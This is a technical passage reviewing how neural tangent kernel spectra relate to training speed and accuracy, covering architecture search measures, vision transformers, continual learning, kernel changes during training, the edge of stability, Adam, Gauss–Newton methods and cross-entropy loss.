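Measuring after a little training helped prediction when the measure also used the labels. Mok and colleagues proposed label-gradient alignment, which compares the NTK matrix with a matrix built from the labels. After a few epochs (passes through the training data), it had a considerable rank correlation with final test accuracy. In random searches of six further collections, choosing by this measure after three epochs gave CIFAR-10 accuracies of 92.2% to 94.4%, while choosing by the condition number before training gave 87.2% to 92.5%. Because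 the first measure used both labels and three epochs of training, this comparison cannot separate their benefits.

Parameter count may explain part of the original correlation. *Revisiting Training-free NAS Metrics* (2022) found that parameter count alone ranks architectures well on NAS-Bench-101 and NAS-Bench-201. Architectures with better-conditioned kernels also tended to have more parameters (τ = 0.36 on NAS-Bench-101 and 0.30 on NAS-Bench-201). Larger networks usually perform better, so a measure that partly tracks size will correlate with accuracy even if conditioning has no effect.

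### Vision transformers

The studies above mainly concern convolutional networks. In *When Training-Free NAS Meets Vision Transformers*, Zhou and Zhu (2024) tested four NTK measures on transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches and use attention to combine information across them. They trained 100 pure transformers and 100 hybrids with convolutional layers, and compared the measures before training with accuracy afterward.

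The next table compares their results with the earlier one. A positive τ means the measure ranks architectures in the expected direction. The last column converts τ to the share of pairs in the right order, ignoring ties.

| Study | Architectures | Measure | Kendall's τ with accuracy | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Gong and Wang | NAS-Bench-201 | Condition number | 0.42 | 71% |
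| Zhou and Zhu | NAS-Bench-201 | Condition number | Over 0.5 | Over 75% |
| Zhou and Zhu | NAS-Bench-201 | Frobenius norm | 0.28 | 64% |
| Zhou and Zhu | Pure transformers | Four measures | −0.05 to 0.07 | 48% to 54% |
| Zhou and Zhu | Hybrids | Best of four | 0.14 | 57% |

With 100 pairs of unrelated values, chance typically produces a τ of about ±0.07. The results for pure transformers are therefore indistinguishable from zero, and the best hybrid result is only about twice the typical chance value.

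Zhou and Zhu attribute the failure to the kernel's preference for low frequencies. Attention smooths its input, but a vision transformer also needs fine detail, and they argue that the NTK measures don't capture how well other parts of the network learn that detail. When they varied only the attention blocks, τ rose by 0.28 for the pure transformers and 0.24 for the hybrids. They then multiplied the NTK matrix, entry by entry, by a second kernel that represents higher frequencies, and report a strong correlation between the result and accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. None of these correlations measures how well the spectrum predicts a transformer's training loss.

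More generally, the theory may not apply to such networks. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) tested infinite-width predictions about optimisation, uncertainty estimates and learning a sequence of tasks, and found that they did not hold for practical architectures of realistic width.

### NTK entropy and trace

Tovey and colleagues trained thousands of networks to classify MNIST digits or predict the fuel efficiency of cars, with random starting weights and training sets of random size. They mainly compared each network's lowest loss on test data with the starting trace and entropy of its NTK, where entropy is the logarithm of the effective rank. A larger starting trace went with a lower test loss in every case. A higher starting entropy also went with a lower test loss for fully connected networks, but not for the convolutional network.

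The relationship was reversed for training loss, which was higher in networks with a higher entropy or trace. This seems to contradict the equation-solving experiments, in which a higher effective rank went with faster training. Tovey and colleagues suggest that the networks with a higher entropy or trace were fitting more modes of the data, which would raise the training loss and lower the test loss.

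The size of the training set could explain these correlations more simply. Adding examples raises both the trace and the maximum possible entropy. More examples are usually harder to fit exactly but improve predictions on new data. The correlations could therefore appear even if the spectrum had no effect of its own.

Tovey and colleagues acknowledge that training-set size matters but argue that it is not the only factor, since some small training sets with high entropy or trace matched the test losses of larger ones. They also compared training sets of equal size, chosen either at random or by a method that picks examples unlike those it has already chosen. The sets chosen by this method gave lower test losses and had a higher starting entropy, a higher trace or both. However, they also covered the problem better, and the comparison did not use training loss as an outcome.

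*Collective variables of neural networks* (Tovey, Krippendorf and colleagues, 2024) tracked both measures, entropy and trace, during training. In most of the small test problems, the entropy fell at first, while the loss was dropping sharply. The entropy then stayed low in small networks but rose again in larger ones, which usually reached lower training and test losses. The trace generally grew throughout training.

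These changes can reverse a ranking made at the start of training. In fully connected ReLU networks on MNIST, adding layers lowered the starting entropy, so a prediction based on it would have favoured the shallower networks. But after 100 epochs, the deeper networks included those with the highest entropy, and they had lower test losses. Networks with tanh activations did not show this pattern.

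The study also covered larger models, including an 18-layer residual network for photographs and a transformer that labelled parts of speech in ancient Greek. In all of them, entropy rose during training without first falling. The measurements on these models often used random samples of only 20 data points, so the entropy could not exceed ln 20, or about 3.0, and fine differences in the tail of the spectrum would not be detectable.

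When a network was learning to play the video game Pong, its entropy and trace rose sharply after about 1,000 training episodes, in the episode just before it began to win points. This is an interesting lead, but it comes from a single game and concerns the game score, not the training loss. In the other models, entropy and loss changed together, and the study did not test whether one predicts the other.

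### The ability to learn new tasks

Networks that learn one task after another often become worse at fitting new ones, a problem called loss of plasticity. Spectral measures are a natural way to predict this loss because the next target is unknown, so the prediction cannot use its coefficients.

*Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) argues for the condition number as follows. If nothing is known about the next task, the ideal NTK matrix has equal eigenvalues, because gradient descent then learns every possible target at the same speed. A suitable learning rate compensates for the scale of the eigenvalues, so only their spread matters. The paper treats equal eigenvalues as ideal only until the new task arrives, because keeping them equal after that would prevent the network from learning useful features.

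However, a single extremely slow mode among 1,000 makes κ enormous, even though the other 999 contain, on average, 99.9% of a random target's squared length. A measure that counts the slow modes should therefore be more informative for typical new tasks.

A fixed threshold for the condition number κ is even harder to justify, because a threshold from one setting may mean little in another. *Path-Coordinated Continual Learning with Neural Tangent Kernel-Justified Plasticity* (2025) reports that a condition number above 10¹¹ signals imminent learning failure. But in the experiments of Xie and colleagues, random initializations of a single untrained network gave condition numbers that differed by factors of more than 100, some above 10¹¹.

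Other work uses the rank of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) cites strong evidence from an earlier study that plasticity declines along with the stable rank of part of this matrix. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. *Continual Learning with Query-Only Attention* (2025) applies the entropy formula for effective rank to the Hessian of attention networks, and takes a stable or rising value as a sign that the networks can still learn. The formula needs adjustment because a Hessian can have negative eigenvalues, for which the logarithm is undefined.

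The choice of outcome matters in this field too. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) studies how much a network gains from a given number of training steps on a new task, which is close to training speed. It uses the ranks of the NTK matrix and the Hessian as diagnostics. *Local Redundancy* (2026) instead uses accuracy on future tasks, and compares several measures on thousands of sequential image-classification tasks. Effective rank correlated less strongly with future accuracy than the paper's own measure, local redundancy, which estimates how well a network can fit data unlike its training data. The comparison controls for the number of tasks the network has already seen, because otherwise any quantity that drifts steadily during training would appear to predict a steady decline in accuracy.

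## What happens when the kernel changes during training?

The exact formula for the training error assumes that the kernel matrix G stays constant throughout training. In networks of ordinary width, G changes, often a lot within the first few passes through the data, so a spectrum computed from the starting weights may describe only the beginning of training. Large steps, adaptive optimisers and other loss functions also change the equation, and therefore which matrix's spectrum matters.

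### The residual equation with a moving kernel

Under gradient flow on the squared error, the residual r obeys

dr/dt = −G(t) r.

This holds at every instant, whatever the width of the network. If G is fixed, each mode decays on its own. If G changes, its eigenvalues λᵢ(t) and its eigenvectors vᵢ(t) both move. The component of the residual along vᵢ is cᵢ = vᵢ·r, and differentiating this product gives

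dcᵢ/dt = −λᵢcᵢ + Σⱼ ωᵢⱼcⱼ,

where ωᵢⱼ is the speed at which vᵢ turns towards vⱼ. The term −λᵢcᵢ is the usual decay, and the sum moves parts of the residual from one mode to another. Because ωᵢⱼ = −ωⱼᵢ, these transfers cancel out in the total, and the squared residual falls at the rate

d‖r‖²/dt = −2 Σᵢ λᵢcᵢ².

Rotating the kernel's eigenvectors can speed up or slow down training even if the eigenvalues stay the same, because it shifts the residual into faster or slower modes.

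Suppose G always has the eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, and its eigenvectors make a quarter turn at constant speed between t = 0 and t = 1, then stop. The fast eigenvector turns towards the initial residual if the residual starts along the slow eigenvector, and away from it if the residual starts along the fast one. The table gives the share of the initial loss that remains.

| Time | Residual starts slow, kernel fixed | Residual starts slow, eigenvectors turn | Residual starts fast, kernel fixed | Residual starts fast, eigenvectors turn |
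|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 46% | 14% | 42% |
| 5 | 90% | 5.7% | 0.005% | 37% |
| 100 | 14% | 0.8% | practically 0 | 5.5% |

The spectrum stays the same throughout training in all four cases, with a condition number of 100 and an effective rank of 1.06, so recomputing it would reveal no change. Predictions from the initial kernel and initial target coefficients would match the two "kernel fixed" columns, which are too pessimistic in one case and far too optimistic in the other.

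### How fast real kernels move

In *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020), Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues tracked the kernel of ResNet20, a 20-layer image-recognition network, over 200 epochs of training on CIFAR photographs. They defined the distance between two kernel matrices as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, with each matrix treated as a long vector. This distance doesn't depend on overall scale, but it does depend on both the eigenvalues and the eigenvectors. The quarter turn in the example above, which leaves the spectrum unchanged, gives a distance of 0.98 out of a possible 1.

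The kernel moved quickly for two or three epochs and then at a slow, constant speed. The slowdown also appeared in runs with a constant learning rate, so reductions in the learning rate didn't cause it.

To measure the effect of these changes, they trained the network normally up to a chosen epoch, then replaced it with its linear approximation at that point and continued training. This fixed the kernel at the one the network had reached. Switching after three or four epochs gave a classification error at least three times lower than switching at the start, and switching after 30 to 90 epochs roughly matched the full 200 epochs of normal training. They stopped each linear run where its test error was lowest, so these figures don't cleanly measure how well each kernel fits the training data. The results still suggest that a spectrum computed after a few epochs describes the rest of training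 much better than one computed at the start.

Fort and colleagues also continued training the full network at a very low learning rate, and it still did better than the linear model if they switched in the first few epochs. So early changes in the kernel matter at finite width even when training is close to gradient flow.

### Unchanged bulk, outliers and heavy tails

How the spectrum changes depends on the optimiser and the learning rate. In *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, Wang, Engel and colleagues (2022) trained one two-layer network in four ways from the same starting weights. The network had 1,000 inputs and 1,500 hidden units, and was trained on 2,000 points. The last column gives the error on new data, which was 0.32 for a model with the initial kernel held fixed.

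| Optimiser | Learning rate | Spectrum after training | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 5 | Unchanged bulk | 0.36 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 0.1 | Unchanged bulk | 0.37 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 22 | Bulk and one outlier | 0.24 |
| Adam | 0.092 | Heavy tail | 0.21 |

They also proved part of the pattern for full-batch gradient descent on the inner weights. If the numbers of inputs, hidden units and training points grow in proportion, and the network is wide enough relative to the input dimension, the NTK matrix changes by at most a constant R in Frobenius norm, however large the network. The squared changes in the eigenvalues therefore add up to at most R², so at most R²/δ² eigenvalues can move by more than δ. If R is 1, at most 100 eigenvalues can move by more than 0.1, whether the matrix has a thousand or a million.

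The bulk of the spectrum can therefore stay unchanged while a few modes change greatly, and those few can hold most of the target. This happened at large learning rates. The outlier eigenvalue appeared only above a threshold learning rate, and its eigenvector was closely aligned with the training labels.

Such an outlier can worsen summaries of the spectrum without slowing training. Suppose that 100 eigenvalues all equal 1 and one of them rises to 50. The condition number rises from 1 to 50, and the effective rank falls from 100 to about 40. Yet at an unchanged learning rate of 0.01, no mode is slower than before, and the mode whose eigenvalue rose, which has probably become aligned with the target, is 50 times faster.

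Wang, Engel and colleagues saw similar patterns in a small convolutional network trained on two classes of CIFAR, where the spectrum kept its shape under gradient descent and developed its heaviest tail under Adam. They also fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to classify the sentiment of tweets. The leading eigenvalue of its last-layer kernel fell at first, while the leading eigenvector became more aligned with the labels. Judging by the eigenvalue alone, one would have expected the model to train more slowly. However, none of these experiments compares training errors. In the learning-rate tests, every run continued until its training loss was below 10⁻⁵.

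Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2024), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Spectrum of Learned Features*, worked out how a single large gradient step can reshape the spectrum. They assume Gaussian inputs and a target that depends on only one direction w* in the input space. The inner weights take one step, with a learning rate proportional to the input dimension, and then stay fixed while ridge regression fits the output weights to fresh data. If the step uses a large enough batch, it changes the inner weights of unit j to approximately

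wⱼ + uⱼw*,

where uⱼ is proportional to the unit's starting output weight. Every feature now responds to w*·x, the one quantity that determines the target, so the columns of the feature matrix A share strong common patterns. The spectrum of AᵀA gains a few outliers that grow with the input dimension. The bulk changes too: in a ReLU example, it became wider and its tail longer.

Their formula predicts the error on new data. The ridge formula for training error also applies exactly, because the inner weights are fixed again after the step. It must use the spectrum of the feature matrix A after the step, not the spectrum of the original random features.

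The outliers don't determine which functions of w*·x the network can fit. With a sigmoid activation and large uⱼ, every unit has much the same S-shaped response to w*·x if all the output weights start at the same value. Dandi and colleagues show that two different starting values are enough to allow responses that rise and fall, and that more values allow more complicated ones.

### Nonlinear differential equations

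Very wide networks normally have a nearly constant kernel, but this can fail when a PINN solves a nonlinear equation. The equation u·u′ = f shows why. If the network's output is φ, the residual at a training point is φφ′ − f. Its slope with respect to a parameter θ is

φ′ · ∂φ/∂θ + φ · ∂φ′/∂θ.

For the linear equation u″ = f, the slope is just ∂φ″/∂θ. In a very wide network, derivatives such as ∂φ/∂θ contribute nearly constant inner products to the kernel, but φ has to change from its random starting values to the solution. That change doesn't affect the kernel for the linear equation, but it does for the nonlinear one, because φ and φ′ are factors in the slope. If φ grows from 0.1 to 1 at a given point, the term φ · ∂φ′/∂θ becomes ten times larger and its contribution to the diagonal of G becomes a hundred times larger.

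Bonfanti, Bruno and Cipriani (2024), in *The Challenges of the Nonlinear Regime for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, write the kernel as

G = Λ G₀ Λᵀ,

where G₀ comes from the network's output and its derivatives, and Λ contains the slopes of the equation with respect to u, u′ and so on. For a network with one hidden layer and the standard 1/√width scaling, G₀ approaches a deterministic matrix at the start of training, but Λ depends on the random initial output. G therefore stays random at infinite width. They also prove that it changes during training by an amount that does not vanish with width, assuming that training gets close to a solution.

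Bonfanti and colleagues compared the linear equation u″ = f with the nonlinear equation u·u′ = f over ten random starts. For the linear equation, as the width grew, the size of the starting kernel stabilized and the kernel changed less during training. Neither happened for the nonlinear equation. The result depends on the scaling, though. They cite earlier work in which a stronger scaling, with a power of the width above one half, gave kernels that do converge for nonlinear equations.

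We still need to measure G(t), but measuring it only at the start of training is not enough. Networks that differ only in their random starting weights can have different spectra at any width, and these spectra can all differ from the spectrum near the solution. The Burgers and Allen–Cahn equations in the earlier experiments are both nonlinear, so the fixed-kernel argument doesn't cover those results even for very wide networks.

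### Large steps and the edge of stability

Gradient flow also leaves out the effects of finite steps. To second order in the learning rate η, a step of gradient descent gives

rₖ₊₁ = (I − ηGₖ)rₖ + ½η²qₖ,

where qₖ measures how much the outputs curve along the step. Its entry for training point i is gᵀHᵢg, where g = Jᵀr is the gradient of the loss and Hᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives of output i with respect to the parameters. In a random-feature model, qₖ is zero.

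Without qₖ, training would diverge once the largest eigenvalue of G exceeded 2/η. In practice, researchers usually monitor the sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian H. For the loss ½‖r‖²,

H = JᵀJ + Σᵢ rᵢHᵢ,

and JᵀJ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as G. The sharpness is therefore close to the largest eigenvalue of G when the residual is small or the outputs curve little.

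Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that sharpness tends to keep rising during training while it is below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. In a VGG image network trained on CIFAR-10 under gradient flow, it rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. The largest stable learning rate calculated from the sharpness therefore fell from about 0.32 at the start to about 0.0009 at the peak.

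With larger learning rates, the sharpness rose to 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and stayed at or just above that value. The residual oscillated and the loss sometimes jumped, but over longer periods the loss kept falling. Training was slower at smaller, stable learning rates. One network took 3,700 iterations at a stable rate and 1,000 at a larger one. When the learning rate was cut partway through a run, the sharpness immediately began to rise towards the new limit. The sharpness rose less in wider networks, shallower networks and networks trained on easier tasks. With small random batches instead of the full dataset, the sharpness did not settle at a fixed value, although the learning rate and batch size still influenced it.

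At the edge of stability, the largest eigenvalue depends more on the learning rate η than on the network. Two networks trained with the same η have nearly the same largest eigenvalue, so their condition numbers can differ only through the smallest. The useful information is in the other eigenvalues of G(t), measured during training, and in the residual's components along the eigenvectors of G(t).

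### Alignment with the target

Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, measured how the eigenvectors move at the edge. They used kernel–target alignment,

yᵀGy / (‖y‖²‖G‖_F),

where y is the vector of targets and ‖G‖_F is the Frobenius norm. This number has a direct connection to training speed. If the outputs start at zero, the relative rate at which the loss first falls is exactly 2‖G‖_F times the alignment. In the two-mode example, with a target along the slow eigenvector, the quarter turn raises the alignment from 0.01 to 1.

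They trained each network at several learning rates until it reached about the same loss. Larger learning rates produced final kernels that aligned more closely with the target and whose leading eigenvectors accounted for more of it. In a two-layer linear network, the eigenvalues changed little apart from their overall scale, so the kernel's change was close to a pure rotation, as in the example. Alignment also increased in a four-layer network and a small vision transformer, each trained on about 2,000 CIFAR images from two classes.

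Most of the increase in alignment came while the sharpness was falling. In the four-layer network, alignment grew by 0.003 to 0.007 per step during those periods and changed by between −0.001 and 0.0003 per step while the sharpness was rising.

For the two-layer linear network, they explain this by writing the kernel as

G = c²K + vvᵀ.

K is the matrix of inner products between the training inputs, and c is the size of the output weights. The vector v is proportional to the network's outputs, so it soon points roughly along the target. Once the largest eigenvalue exceeds the limit, the residual along the top eigenvector grows and changes sign at every step. These oscillations shrink c but lengthen v, through a term proportional to η² that is missing from gradient flow. vvᵀ then makes up more of the kernel, and the leading eigenvectors turn towards the target. The proof assumes that only one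 eigenvalue crosses the limit.

As further evidence, Jiang and colleagues used the central flow, an equation from earlier work that smooths out the oscillations. It adds a penalty on sharpness to gradient flow. In terms of the residual at the smoothed parameters, it becomes

dr/dt = −η[Gr + J∇⟨Σ, H⟩],

where ⟨Σ, H⟩ is a weighted sum of the entries of the Hessian, with weights Σ that depend on the oscillations. When they removed the penalty partway through training, the alignment was lower than with it.

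These experiments hold the final loss fixed, so they don't show how much training time the rotation saves. Alignment with the target also differs from alignment with the residual. Late in training, the fast modes have converged, and the small remaining residual may lie mostly in slow modes even if the kernel is well aligned with the target as a whole.

### Adam

Adam divides the step for each parameter by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's recent gradients. Without momentum, the step is −ηD⁻¹Jᵀr, where D is the diagonal matrix of these estimates. The residual then changes by approximately −ηG_D r, with

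G_D = JD⁻¹Jᵀ.

This preconditioned kernel, not G, sets the speed of each mode. Momentum adds a fraction β of the previous change. If J and D vary slowly,

rₖ₊₁ = rₖ + β(rₖ − rₖ₋₁) − η(1 − β)G_D rₖ.

The stability limit for the eigenvalues of G_D is 2(1 + β)/(η(1 − β)), or 38/η for the usual β of 0.9.

G depends on the inputs and the weights, but G_D also depends on the targets, through the gradients in D, so a spectrum computed without labels cannot determine the condition number of G_D. Suppose that J is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.1, so that G has eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, and that D contains the sizes of the current gradients. If the residual is (1, 1), the gradient is (1, 0.1) and G_D has eigenvalues 1 and 0.1, so its condition number is 10, compared with 100 for G. If the residual is (0.1, 1), both gradients are 0.1 and G_D has eigenvalues 10 and 0.1, so its condition number is 100,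 the same as for G.

*Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022) found that when real networks were trained using full-batch Adam with a β of 0.9, the largest eigenvalue of the preconditioned Hessian typically settled at 38/η, while that of the ordinary Hessian usually kept rising. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) suggests that Adam tolerates a wide range of settings because momentum raises the stability limit and preconditioning lets the ordinary Hessian's largest eigenvalue keep growing.

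Even the largest preconditioned eigenvalue can be a poor guide to stability. Fong and Yang (2026), in *Adam at the Edge of Stability*, found that it can stay well above the stability limit, particularly without momentum. A direction with high curvature where the gradient is practically zero has a large eigenvalue but no effect on training. Fong and Yang instead propose active curvature, the curvature along the preconditioned gradient. When the Hessian is close to JᵀJ, active curvature is a weighted average of the eigenvalues of G_D in which mode i has weight λᵢcᵢ², so it depends on the residual's components as well as the spectrum.

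Active curvature stayed near the stability limit whenever training was at the edge of stability, in networks ranging from small fully connected ones to the language model GPT-2 medium. Fong and Yang trace this to feedback through D. When the curvature exceeds the limit, oscillations make the gradients grow, which increases D and lowers the preconditioned curvature. When it falls below the limit, the gradients shrink and the curvature rises again. Near the limit, successive gradients point in nearly opposite directions. Averaging the weights over successive steps removed much of the oscillation and often gave a lower loss, so some of Adam's training error at a given step comes from oscillation rather than slow modes.

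### Second-order methods

Second-order methods use curvature to rescale the whole step. The damped Gauss–Newton method moves the parameters by −η(JᵀJ + γI)⁻¹Jᵀr, where γ is a positive constant. In continuous time, the residual obeys

dr/dt = −G(G + γI)⁻¹r,

so each eigenvalue λ of the kernel becomes λ/(λ + γ). With fixed features, a full step (η = 1) multiplies each component of the residual by γ/(λ + γ), the same factor as in ridge regression, and each further step multiplies it by that factor again. The table shows the effect for γ = 10⁻⁴.

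| Eigenvalue of G | Eigenvalue after rescaling | Gradient descent steps to halve the component, η = 1 | Gauss–Newton steps to halve it, η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9999 | 1 | 1 |
| 10⁻² | 0.99 | 69 | 1 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.5 | about 6,900 | 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0099 | about 690,000 | 70 |

The spectrum to measure is therefore that of G(G + γI)⁻¹. This matrix has a condition number of about 100 here, compared with a million for G. The most important quantity is how much of the residual lies in modes where G's eigenvalues are well below γ.

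Bonfanti and colleagues prove that without damping, every rescaled eigenvalue is either 0 or 1 at any width and throughout training, even as J changes. If J keeps full rank, all the eigenvalues are 1, and the rotation of the eigenvectors no longer affects training speed. In their tests, PINNs for the Burgers equation reached a solution error of about 10⁻⁵ with a damped method of this kind and about 10⁻³ with Adam or L-BFGS. These networks had only five hidden layers of 20 units, and storing JᵀJ becomes impractical for larger ones.

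Riedl, Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2026), in *Global Convergence of Second-Order Methods for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, extend the theory to damped Newton and Gauss–Newton methods for linear second-order equations, using networks with one hidden layer in the limit of infinite width. In this limit, the kernel is constant and both methods rescale its eigenvalues in the same way. The loss then falls to zero even if the eigenvalues have no positive lower bound. Any fixed number of leading modes converges exponentially, but no single exponential rate holds for all modes.

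A smaller γ makes the leading eigenvalues more equal, but the smallest γ for which the finite-width theorem holds depends on the width. For a fixed number of steps, the difference between a network of width M and the infinite-width limit is of order M^(−1/4) under the most favourable scaling.

Some practical optimisers approximate this rescaling one layer at a time. SOAP, for example, keeps a separate preconditioner for each weight matrix. *Coupling-Robust Accuracy in Multiphysics Physics Informed Neural Networks via Kronecker-Preconditioned Optimization* (2026) cites work showing that, under certain assumptions, SOAP approximates Gauss–Newton without the connections between layers. For a preconditioner P, the matrix to measure is JPJᵀ. If P were exactly Gauss–Newton within each of L layers, JPJᵀ would be a sum of L matrices, each with eigenvalues of at most 1. Its eigenvalues could then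 lie anywhere between 0 and L, so its spectrum need not be flat.

### Cross-entropy loss

Image classifiers and language models usually train with cross-entropy loss, which penalises low probabilities for the correct labels. With two classes, the network's output f at each training point gives a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−f)), and the label y is 0 or 1. The slope of the loss with respect to f is e = p − y, which takes the place of the residual. Under gradient flow, the outputs obey df/dt = −Ge, and the errors obey

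de/dt = −SGe,

where S is a diagonal matrix with the entries p(1 − p). With more classes, S has a small block for each training point instead of a single number.

The relevant eigenvalues are those of S^(1/2)GS^(1/2), which are the same as those of SG. They change during training even if G is constant, because S depends on the predictions. An entry of S is 0.25 when the network gives each label a probability of 50%, and 0.0099 when it gives the correct label a probability of 99%, so a prediction that is already confident and correct improves about 25 times more slowly.

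The spectra of the Hessian and the NTK matrix can move in opposite directions because the Hessian includes S, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the network's outputs, and the NTK matrix does not. In the cross-entropy experiments of Cohen and colleagues, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian usually dropped at the end of training, while that of the NTK matrix continued to rise.

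The shape of the loss curve changes too. For cross-entropy loss on a single training point with label 1 and a constant kernel value λ, the output f changes at the rate df/dt = λ(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of label 1. Late in training, both 1 − p and the loss are close to e^(−f), so f grows as ln(λt) and the loss falls as 1/(λt). Each halving of the loss therefore takes twice as long as the previous one. With squared error and the same kernel, the halving time would be constant.
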